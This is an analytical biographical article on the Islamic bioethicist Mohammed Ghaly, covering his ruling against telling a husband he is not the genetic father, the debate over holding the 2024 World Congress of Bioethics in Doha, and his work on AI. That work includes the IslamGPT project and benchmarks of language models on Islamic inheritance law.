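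Ghaly mentions neither grant in his acknowledgements. He thanks geneticists in the Gulf, who had been sending him questions since 2013, and the World Innovation Summit for Health, a Doha-based organisation. The summit had already published *Genomics in the Gulf Region and Islamic Ethics*, a report by Ghaly, Sadoun and colleagues, including the geneticists Fowzan Alkuraya and Said Ismail. Qatar's health ministry also asked Ghaly to draft a national policy on genomic research, and he prints the draft as an appendix.

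Ghaly sorts disclosures into the five classes that jurists use for all human acts. He gives no examples of the neutral class, which covers any disclosure that does not belong in the other four.

| Judgement on disclosure | Example | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Warning people before a test that incidental findings may turn up | Consent must be informed |
| Obligatory | A genetic risk of a fatal reaction to certain anaesthetics | The duty to save life |
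| Recommended | Variants on a list kept by American medical geneticists, mostly linked to heart disease and cancer | A probable medical benefit |
| Reprehensible | Evidence that a person does not descend from the tribe they claim | Weak evidence and possible harm to social standing |
| Prohibited | Telling a man that he is not his child's genetic father | Lineage, confidentiality and harm to the family |

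The scheme's rulings vary with the circumstances. Disclosing a finding from the American list is more strongly recommended in a clinic than in a research project, which may have no money or staff for follow-up care. Disclosure becomes reprehensible or even prohibited if the person has asked not to know. Ghaly does not recommend searching for all the listed genes as strongly as disclosing findings, since the work could overburden laboratories in many Muslim countries. In his definition, someone who does a reprehensible act incurs no blame, but in a chapter abstract he calls such acts blameworthy.

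### The case of the husband who is not the father

Suppose a child has a recessive disorder, which normally requires a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. Tests done to explain the illness show that the mother carries the faulty copy and her husband does not. They have incidentally revealed that he is very probably not the genetic father. Should anyone tell him?

Ghaly begins with lineage (*nasab*). Most jurists hold that marriage makes a man the father of his wife's children, relying on a saying of the Prophet that the child belongs to the marriage bed. Once that fatherhood exists in religious law, a DNA test cannot undo it. Only the husband can contest it, through a court procedure in which he and his wife swear opposing oaths. Ghaly therefore concludes that disclosing the test result would only do harm.

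Unlike a judge, who has to settle disputes over paternity, a doctor has to keep patients' secrets, a duty that Ghaly finds in both medieval manuals on physicians' conduct and modern Islamic codes. He also warns that if the husband were told, the woman could lose her life and all her children could find it harder to marry. The finding does not prove adultery, because she may have been raped. Even if she did commit adultery, Muslims should normally conceal other people's sins (*satr*). Ghaly therefore concludes that telling the husband is prohibited, and advises laboratories to design their tests to avoid such findings.

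Ayman Salih, a jurist at Qatar University, takes the opposite view in a 2020 book in Arabic, which Ghaly discusses fairly and at length. Salih thinks that genetic descent was always the real basis of lineage, and that early jurists relied on marriage only because they had no better evidence. He therefore considers a false attribution of paternity a wrong, which Muslims have a duty to oppose. Since only the laboratory staff know about it, they must disclose it. Salih also cites the case of a woman who told a married couple that she had breastfed both of them, which in Islamic law would make them siblings. The Prophet told the husband to leave his wife. Salih concludes that the truth about kinship matters more than keeping a family together.

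Ghaly replies that Salih reduces lineage to genetics. Breastfeeding creates kinship without a genetic link, and new techniques can give a child genetic material from more than one woman, so genes will not always identify a single mother. Salih himself could not decide whether the man who supplied the DNA for a cloned child would be its father or its twin. Ghaly also objects that Salih argues only as a jurist and gives too little weight to medical ethics and the concealment of sins.

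He does not directly answer the argument from the breastfed couple, which is probably Salih's best. One possible answer is that the couple were living in a forbidden marriage, whereas a man who unknowingly raises another man's child does nothing forbidden.

Ghaly's argument from lineage is weaker than he suggests. The husband has a way to contest his fatherhood, but he can hardly use it if nobody tells him he has reason to. Silence also creates a practical problem if the couple ask about the risk for their next child. A counsellor who assumes that both are carriers would say one in four, when the risk for a child of this husband is close to zero. Ghaly's prohibition concerns the husband, so the counsellor could perhaps speak to the mother alone, but Ghaly does not discuss this. His arguments from confidentiality and from the danger to the woman are stronger. Salih partly accepts them, since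 he excuses doctors who would face serious penalties for speaking and forbids disclosure where the woman might be killed. Ghaly points out that these exceptions make Salih's rule inapplicable for the time being.

Most secular bioethicists who have written on the question also oppose telling the husband, largely to protect the mother's privacy and the family. This agreement bears on a dispute about whether religious arguments belong in bioethics. Ghaly notes that in 2018 the journal *Developing World Bioethics* decided to restrict "exclusively religious contributions", and he quotes the bioethicist Timothy Murphy, who thinks that attempts to discern God's commands are idiosyncratic. Ghaly answers that Islamic reasoning has a logic that outsiders can check. He is right, but consistency alone will not persuade anyone who rejects the premises. Non-Muslim readers are more likely to be persuaded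 by his arguments about confidentiality and harm, which they can accept without sharing his view of lineage.

### A journal and a degree

Ghaly is also the founding editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Islamic Ethics*, which started in 2017. In its announcement, *Journal of Islamic Ethics (JIE)*, CILE said that Tariq Ramadan, then its executive director, had signed the founding contract with Brill. Qatar Foundation sponsored the project, and the articles are free to read. The journal takes work on ethics in Islamic philosophy, theology, mysticism and jurisprudence. McGill Library's *The Journal of Islamic Ethics* lists the areas this work may address, which include the arts, economics, migration and medicine. Scopus indexes the journal.

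According to CILE, the first issue included book reviews and an article by Khaled Abou El Fadl, a scholar of Islamic law in Los Angeles. Ghaly introduced the issue with a five-page editorial, *The Journal of Islamic Ethics: A Pressing Demand and a Promising Field*, in which he credits twentieth-century scholars such as Muhammad Draz, George Hourani and Fazlur Rahman with making Islamic ethics a subject of critical study.

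Ghaly was the founding coordinator of HBKU's MA in Applied Islamic Ethics from September 2019 until 2020. The university wanted students to learn how to draw on Islamic cultural and religious traditions to work out positions on ethical dilemmas. The degree's forerunner was a specialisation in Islamic thought and applied ethics at the College of Islamic Studies. Two students in that specialisation did most of the language editing and referencing for the genome volume.

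The journal's 2025 volume includes an issue on the environment, which Ghaly introduced with Birgit Krawietz of Freie Universität Berlin. In the abstract in the university's *Reassembling Creation* (2025), they complain that writers on Islamic environmental ethics either copy the global debate or repeat doctrine uncritically. They propose a systematic search of the whole tradition, divided into disciplines, sub-disciplines and specialised genres. Ghaly took a similar approach in his 2024 book, where he used the manuals on physicians' conduct for material on confidentiality.

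## Head of CILE: world bioethics, AI projects and his present position (2021–2026)

Ghaly became head of CILE in 2022, evidently in an acting capacity at first, since he still signed an article as "CILE Acting Director" in March 2023. CILE's website listed him as head in October 2026. He remains professor of Islam and biomedical ethics and editor of the *Journal of Islamic Ethics*. According to Hamad Bin Khalifa University, he has also been an adjunct professor in its College of Health and Life Sciences since 2019. Between 2014 and 2019 he held visiting posts at Georgetown's Kennedy Institute of Ethics, Oxford and Erasmus University Rotterdam.

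### The World Congress of Bioethics in Doha

In 2022 CILE and the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH) won a bid to host the 17th World Congress of Bioethics, the main meeting of the International Association of Bioethics (IAB). Ghaly chaired the congress, which took place in Doha from 3 to 6 June 2024 and was the first in the Arab world. Richie (2025), in *IAB 17th World Congress*, counts 855 registrants, plus 62 for the accompanying feminist bioethics conference, from 74 countries. Some took part online. The theme was "Religion, Culture and Global Bioethics", and the ten topics included disability, genomics and artificial intelligence, all of which Ghaly had worked on.

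The dispute over the location began more than a year earlier, with a letter by five Dutch bioethicists. Van der Graaf, Jongsma and colleagues (2023), in *The ethics of ethics conferences*, accepted that Doha would bring a more diverse audience and chances for mutual learning. But they had "huge moral concerns" about Qatar's human rights violations, including its treatment of migrant workers and women, and about corruption, the criminalisation of LGBTQI+ people and the climate impact. They asked the field to debate whether it was ethically problematic to organise or attend the congress. According to BioEdge, which quotes more of the letter, they also feared for freedom of speech and warned of "ethics washing", the use of an ethics conference to improve an authoritarian state's reputation. Feminist bioethicists had a further grievance, because their network meets in the same city as the IAB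 and, according to IJFAB's *Organizers’ Note*, the IAB chose Doha without consulting the network's leaders.

Ghaly, El Akoum and Afdhal (2023) replied for the hosts in *Bioethics and the thorny question of diversity*. El Akoum and Afdhal both worked for WISH, so all three were defending their own bid. They pointed out that the IAB had answered the concerns in a public list of questions and answers, which it had never done before, and that critics had received individual replies. They supported debate about contentious issues like this one, provided that its criteria were "informed, consistent and equitable". They also argued that bioethicists could become a truly global community only by learning from different moral traditions.

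The demand for consistency is partly justified. Nobody asked the IAB to defend holding its 2018 congress in Bangalore, although academic freedom in India had been declining. But an association could also be consistent by applying stricter standards everywhere, so the argument does not show that Doha was a good choice.

Ghaly and four colleagues, among them the IAB's president Nancy Jecker, then proposed seven principles for choosing a conference site. A site should, for example, be green, allow the free exchange of ideas and leave no one behind. The *American Journal of Bioethics* published fifteen commentaries on the proposal, and the five replied jointly. In *The Ethics of International Bioethics Conferencing*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) quote Craig Klugman, who wrote that as a gay man he would have to go back into the closet or risk harassment and arrest. Others objected that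 online attendance was a second-class option for LGBTQ+ members, and Udo Schüklenk compared it to sending them to the back of the bus.

The five authors rejected that comparison because Rosa Parks faced discrimination from her own state every day, while a foreign visitor can choose whether to travel. They acknowledged the danger, citing Human Rights Watch on arbitrary arrests and beatings of LGBT people in Qatar, and condemned these abuses. Their main argument was that LGBTQ+ Qataris face this threat daily, and that visitors could show solidarity by engaging with them in person as well as by staying away.

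Three of the commentators, Ozisik, Dellgren and Emanuel, answered this well by observing that holding the congress in Doha put LGBTQ+ visitors at risk, whereas holding it elsewhere would not have endangered anyone from the Middle East. Jecker and colleagues also weaken their own case for engagement by acknowledging that criticizing the government is a crime in Qatar. The hosts promised free discussion at the venue, but Qataris would still have to live under those laws after the visitors left. The better argument for Doha concerns scholars from the region, who had never had a world congress nearby and wrote none of the fifteen commentaries.

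After war broke out in the Middle East in 2023, Ghaly used the response to propose immediate talks about moving the congress online if there were a wider regional war, public unrest in Qatar, threats against the organisers, or a Qatari ban on visitors from particular countries. His co-authors agreed, and added that similar threats against LGBTQ+ people would also make them reconsider.

In an editorial in Bioethics Today's *Qatar’s Bioethics Meeting and A Reply from IAB Organizers* (2024), David Magnus called the decision "a major mistake". His most specific charge was that Qatar Foundation, which owns HBKU and runs WISH, was the state's main vehicle for buying influence in academia. He compared this with the tobacco industry, which had often paid for good science to blunt criticism.

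Ghaly and twelve others signed the reply. They conceded that no sharp line separates the hosts from the government, but noted that Georgetown, Cornell and Northwestern also have ties to the foundation. They argued that what matters is how much freedom academics have within such a relationship. This is a reasonable test, but the concession weakens an earlier answer. When critics brought up Qatar's carbon emissions, Ghaly and his four co-authors had replied that a university, not the government, was hosting the congress, and that reply depends on a clearer separation than the signatories described to Magnus.

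Looking back, Richie writes of a "resounding consensus" that taking part did not mean approving of the government. She had joined the debate herself and cites no survey, and the people most likely to disagree had presumably not attended.

### The religious theme and a new association

Schüklenk also found the congress's religious theme disappointing, because he thought religious arguments lack global reach and do not meet the standard of public reason, under which people who propose rules for everybody should give reasons that everybody could accept. *On Religious Influence in Bioethics* (2025) takes up the complaint after the event and criticises sessions in which speakers presented religious values without argument, as if those values carried moral weight on their own.

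Ghaly defended the theme with five co-authors in *Religion Welcome Here* (2025). They want an inclusive version of public reason, in which religious reasons can sometimes help to justify policy. Their example is Tunisia, where the state justifies its ban on polygamy with a particular reading of the Qur'an, and so appeals to reasons that most citizens accept. The example works well because many secular readers also support the ban. It is less clear what Ghaly and his co-authors would tell a minority that rejects both the reading and the law. In Qatar, by the article's own figures, 88 percent of residents are not citizens, so reasons that persuade most citizens may persuade only a small share of the people living under the law.

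The congress also led to the International Islamic Bioethics Association, of which Ghaly is founding president. The association is based at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), where it held its two-day first meeting. According to the university's report of 21 December 2025, *New Association reinforces HBKU’s position as a global hub for Islamic ethics*, Ghaly opened the meeting with an address called "A Voice, Not an Echo: Islamic Bioethics in Dialogue with the World". The programme included a roundtable with Qatar's health and biomedical institutions and a public lecture on AI and gene editing. HBKU is so far the only source for the association's importance, and its report describes a meeting and a call for Islamic bioethics to have a bigger role, but mentions no guidance or research from the association.

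### AI in medicine and at work

Ghaly's grants for work on AI go back to 2021. Hamad Bin Khalifa University lists him as one of several investigators on a project about "smart services", which use machine learning in networks of connected devices (March 2021 to September 2023). He was also one of the investigators on B. Solaiman's project on regulating AI in medicine in Qatar and the Middle East (June 2021 to June 2024). In June 2025, Solaiman, Ghaly and four others published a paper in *npj Digital Medicine* on a "True Lifecycle Approach" to governing AI in healthcare, which presented the Gulf states as a model for other countries. Ghaly is the fourth of six authors, so his own views on AI are easier to find in his solo work.

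In his talk *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI* on 26 April 2023, Ghaly named three challenges. The first is the question of whether a machine may take over religious roles, such as leading prayer or issuing fatwas. Dubai had launched an automated fatwa service in 2019. The second is that AI raises questions about a Muslim's whole worldview, which Ghaly illustrated with the idea that God breathes a soul into human beings. The third is for Gulf governments, which want AI principles that fit both international standards and their own religious culture.

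He pursued the first two in an article on AI and work, which starts from the claim that work is good in itself. Theologians taught that God guarantees provision for every creature, but that people normally have to make an effort to get it, as birds and ants do. Jurists made it a duty to earn enough for oneself and one's dependants. Some early Sufis objected that earning a living shows too little trust in God. Al-Muhasibi (d. 857), a Sufi himself, answered that trust belongs to the heart, so a person can work and still trust God. Ghaly concludes that nobody should aim for a society in which machines do the work and people are idle, even if it made them richer.

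This conclusion goes further than much of his evidence. The jurists' duty exists to meet needs, and might lapse if machines met them. The theologians, too, assume that provision does not arrive by itself. The philosophers al-Tawhidi and Miskawayh support his conclusion better, since they thought that the waking mind is always active and turns to useless things if it has nothing useful to do. Ghaly seems to see the difficulty, since he ends by asking whether AI will make the Sufi minority's view more attractive.

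He doesn't oppose automation as such. When printing reached Istanbul, scribes carried an empty coffin towards the graveyard in protest, and some scholars issued fatwas against printed religious books. Scholars later came to see printing as a blessing. He is more worried about the workers automation displaces. Receptionists and couriers who lose their jobs will rarely get the new ones in robotics, so he thinks they are entitled to financial protection and, in the long run, to meaningful work.

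In the article, Ghaly also answers Muslim engineers who had asked the fatwa website Islamweb whether they could build humanoid robots. In several fatwas, Islamweb compared robots to statues of living beings, which most jurists prohibit, and advised engineers to leave out an essential part such as the head. Ghaly replies that jurists prohibited such statues because people might worship them and because the sculptor seemed to imitate God's creation of living things. He sees no sign that Muslims today are tempted to worship statues, and he thinks automata, the mechanical figures of medieval engineers, are a closer precedent for robots.

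Ghaly's strongest example is al-Qarafi, the same jurist who explained why the law had accepted impossibly long pregnancies. Al-Qarafi shared the majority view on statues, yet he built moving figures of people and animals, and the only shortcoming he admitted was that he could not make them speak. Ghaly knows of no jurist who objected, though he adds that the literature still needs a thorough review. He quotes no argument from al-Qarafi for treating moving figures differently from statues, but al-Qarafi's practice is good evidence that a strict jurist could treat them differently.

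Ghaly argues that a robot could not lead the prayer, even though it might recite the Qur'an better than many imams, because an imam must be a living human being with religious duties. Nor can a robot have the rights of an animal. Jurists protect people and animals because they have souls, and Ghaly argues that only God gives souls and that no authoritative scholar has ever attributed one to anything else. He therefore classes robots as valuable property that people can buy or lease, and says they cannot be liable for the damage they cause. In his view, owners should still treat robots well for the sake of their own character.

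Ghaly leaves aside whether future AI systems might be conscious, which is consistent with his approach of making protection depend on the soul. But his argument has a gap. If only God can give a soul, then engineers cannot put one in a robot, but it does not follow that God never would. On that point Ghaly relies mainly on scholars who had no such machines to consider.

### IslamGPT

Since April 2024 Ghaly has led "Transforming Islamic Studies in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence", a project to develop "IslamGPT 1.0", an AI tool for working with Arabic sources. Qatar's research council funds the project until April 2027. The team includes investigators Mutaz AlKhatib, Samer Rashwani and Emad Mohamed, postdoctoral fellow Abdessalam Bouchekif, and two research assistants.

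The team's published research so far tests how well existing language models handle Islamic knowledge. *CVPD at QIAS 2025 Shared Task* (2025) cites an overview of QIAS 2025 whose nine authors include all seven members of the team. QIAS is a shared task, a competition in which research groups work on the same problem with the same data. One part tested general knowledge of jurisprudence, hadith and Qur'anic commentary, and the other tested inheritance law.

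Inheritance suits such a test because the rules are strict and the arithmetic can be awkward. Suppose a man leaves a wife, two daughters and both parents. The wife is due an eighth, the daughters two thirds between them and each parent a sixth. These shares add up to 27/24 of the estate, so Sunni jurists reduce them all in proportion, and the wife receives a ninth. Before calculating the shares, a model has to work out who inherits, since some relatives exclude others.

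Ghaly and five members of his team also wrote *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025), which compares seven models on inheritance problems. They examined the models' justifications as well as their answers, and found specific failures of reasoning. One of the competitors, AlDahoul (2025), combined two Gemini models and OpenAI's o3 by having them vote on each answer. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* describes this method, which reached up to 92.7 percent accuracy and came third. Even at that accuracy, about one case in fourteen is wrong, which is a high error rate for families who would use the answers to divide an estate.

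The competition continued in 2026, and some entrants relied less on the language model alone. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) describes a system that generates 100,000 artificial cases, retrieves relevant material to guide the model, and checks the output with fixed rules. Combining the model with fixed rules is sensible, because software could calculate basic shares well before language models existed. *MAWARITH* (2026) has since added another dataset and benchmark for inheritance problems.

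These studies are useful groundwork, but they test other developers' models, so they do not show how well IslamGPT works. Inheritance problems also usually have one correct answer within a given school of law, unlike many of the questions in Ghaly's books. A model that divides estates perfectly might still give poor guidance on whether a doctor should tell a husband that he is not his child's father, a question on which Ghaly and Ayman Salih disagree after reading many of the same sources.

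### The AI ethics conference and the Global Alliance

On 28 and 29 September 2025 Ghaly chaired an HBKU conference on AI and diverse moral traditions, which covered healthcare, security, urban design, finance, work and education. In his welcome message, published in HBKU's *AI Ethics*, he wrote that dealing with AI takes more than calculating technical benefits and harms, and that moral traditions should meet technology "on equal footing". The conference's partners included the communications ministry, UNESCO and a Cambridge research centre on AI. Its sponsors were the health ministry and Barzan Holdings, a Qatari defence company.

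Hamad Bin Khalifa University claims that the conference raised the profile of alternatives to a "still predominantly Western-centric discourse". The claim comes only from the university, which organised the conference, and a later CILE seminar shows how hard it is to promote such alternatives in practice. For that seminar, "Seminal Texts in AI Ethics", the university invited four authors from Northern Illinois University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Vienna and the European Trade Union Institute to discuss their books. The choice of speakers supports Ghaly's description of the field but did little to change the field.

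Ghaly now co-chairs the Global Alliance for AI Ethics (GAAIE). HBKU hosts the alliance, which began in Geneva in July 2026 alongside the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the launch, he called the existing debate "a Western-centric echo" that had left major non-Western civilisations "digitally marginalized", according to Qatar News Agency's *HBKU*. The alliance wants AI ethics to focus less on prohibition and more on enabling good innovation, which resembles Ghaly's earlier complaint that Islamic bioethics dwells on what is permitted.

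His article on work supports the charge better than the launch statements do. Ghaly reviewed official AI documents from the Gulf and found little in them from the Islamic tradition. Dubai's 2019 guidelines aimed at universal principles. Qatar's national strategy of the same year, which HBKU's own computing institute helped to write, mentioned Islamic philosophy only in passing. Saudi Arabia's 2022 principles affirmed cultural values but hardly explained what difference these would make. Ghaly is right that Islamic ethics has had little influence on AI policy, but Western dominance cannot be the whole explanation, because Gulf governments wrote these documents themselves.

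The alliance has two main plans. A Global AI Ethics Observatory would independently audit AI systems, score them on ethics and compare them. A Global Heritage AI Project would coordinate the digitisation of neglected archives and of material in languages for which developers have little data, including, according to the alliance, Arabic. The heritage project is close to Ghaly's earlier work on the Georgetown database and his current work on IslamGPT. The observatory is new for him, and the launch report does not explain whose ethical standards it would use. This is a difficult question because the alliance wants to represent many traditions, which may disagree about the same system.

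Independence could be another problem. According to Qatar News Agency's *GAAIE*, a report of 9 July 2026, Qatar's communications minister announced the alliance, which the agency presented as a milestone for the country. Qatar's ambassador to the UN in Geneva hoped the launch would display the country's "values-led technological leadership". None of this prevents honest audits, but it recalls Magnus's objection about the hosts of the congress. The observatory would have to show that it could give a Qatari system a bad score.

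By its launch, the alliance had set up an advisory board and held a roundtable where UN-nominated experts met to develop a plan for working with international institutions. The evidence for this comes from the state-run Qatar News Agency and the alliance's own organisers. The observatory and the heritage project were still proposals, and the agency gave no dates or budgets for either.
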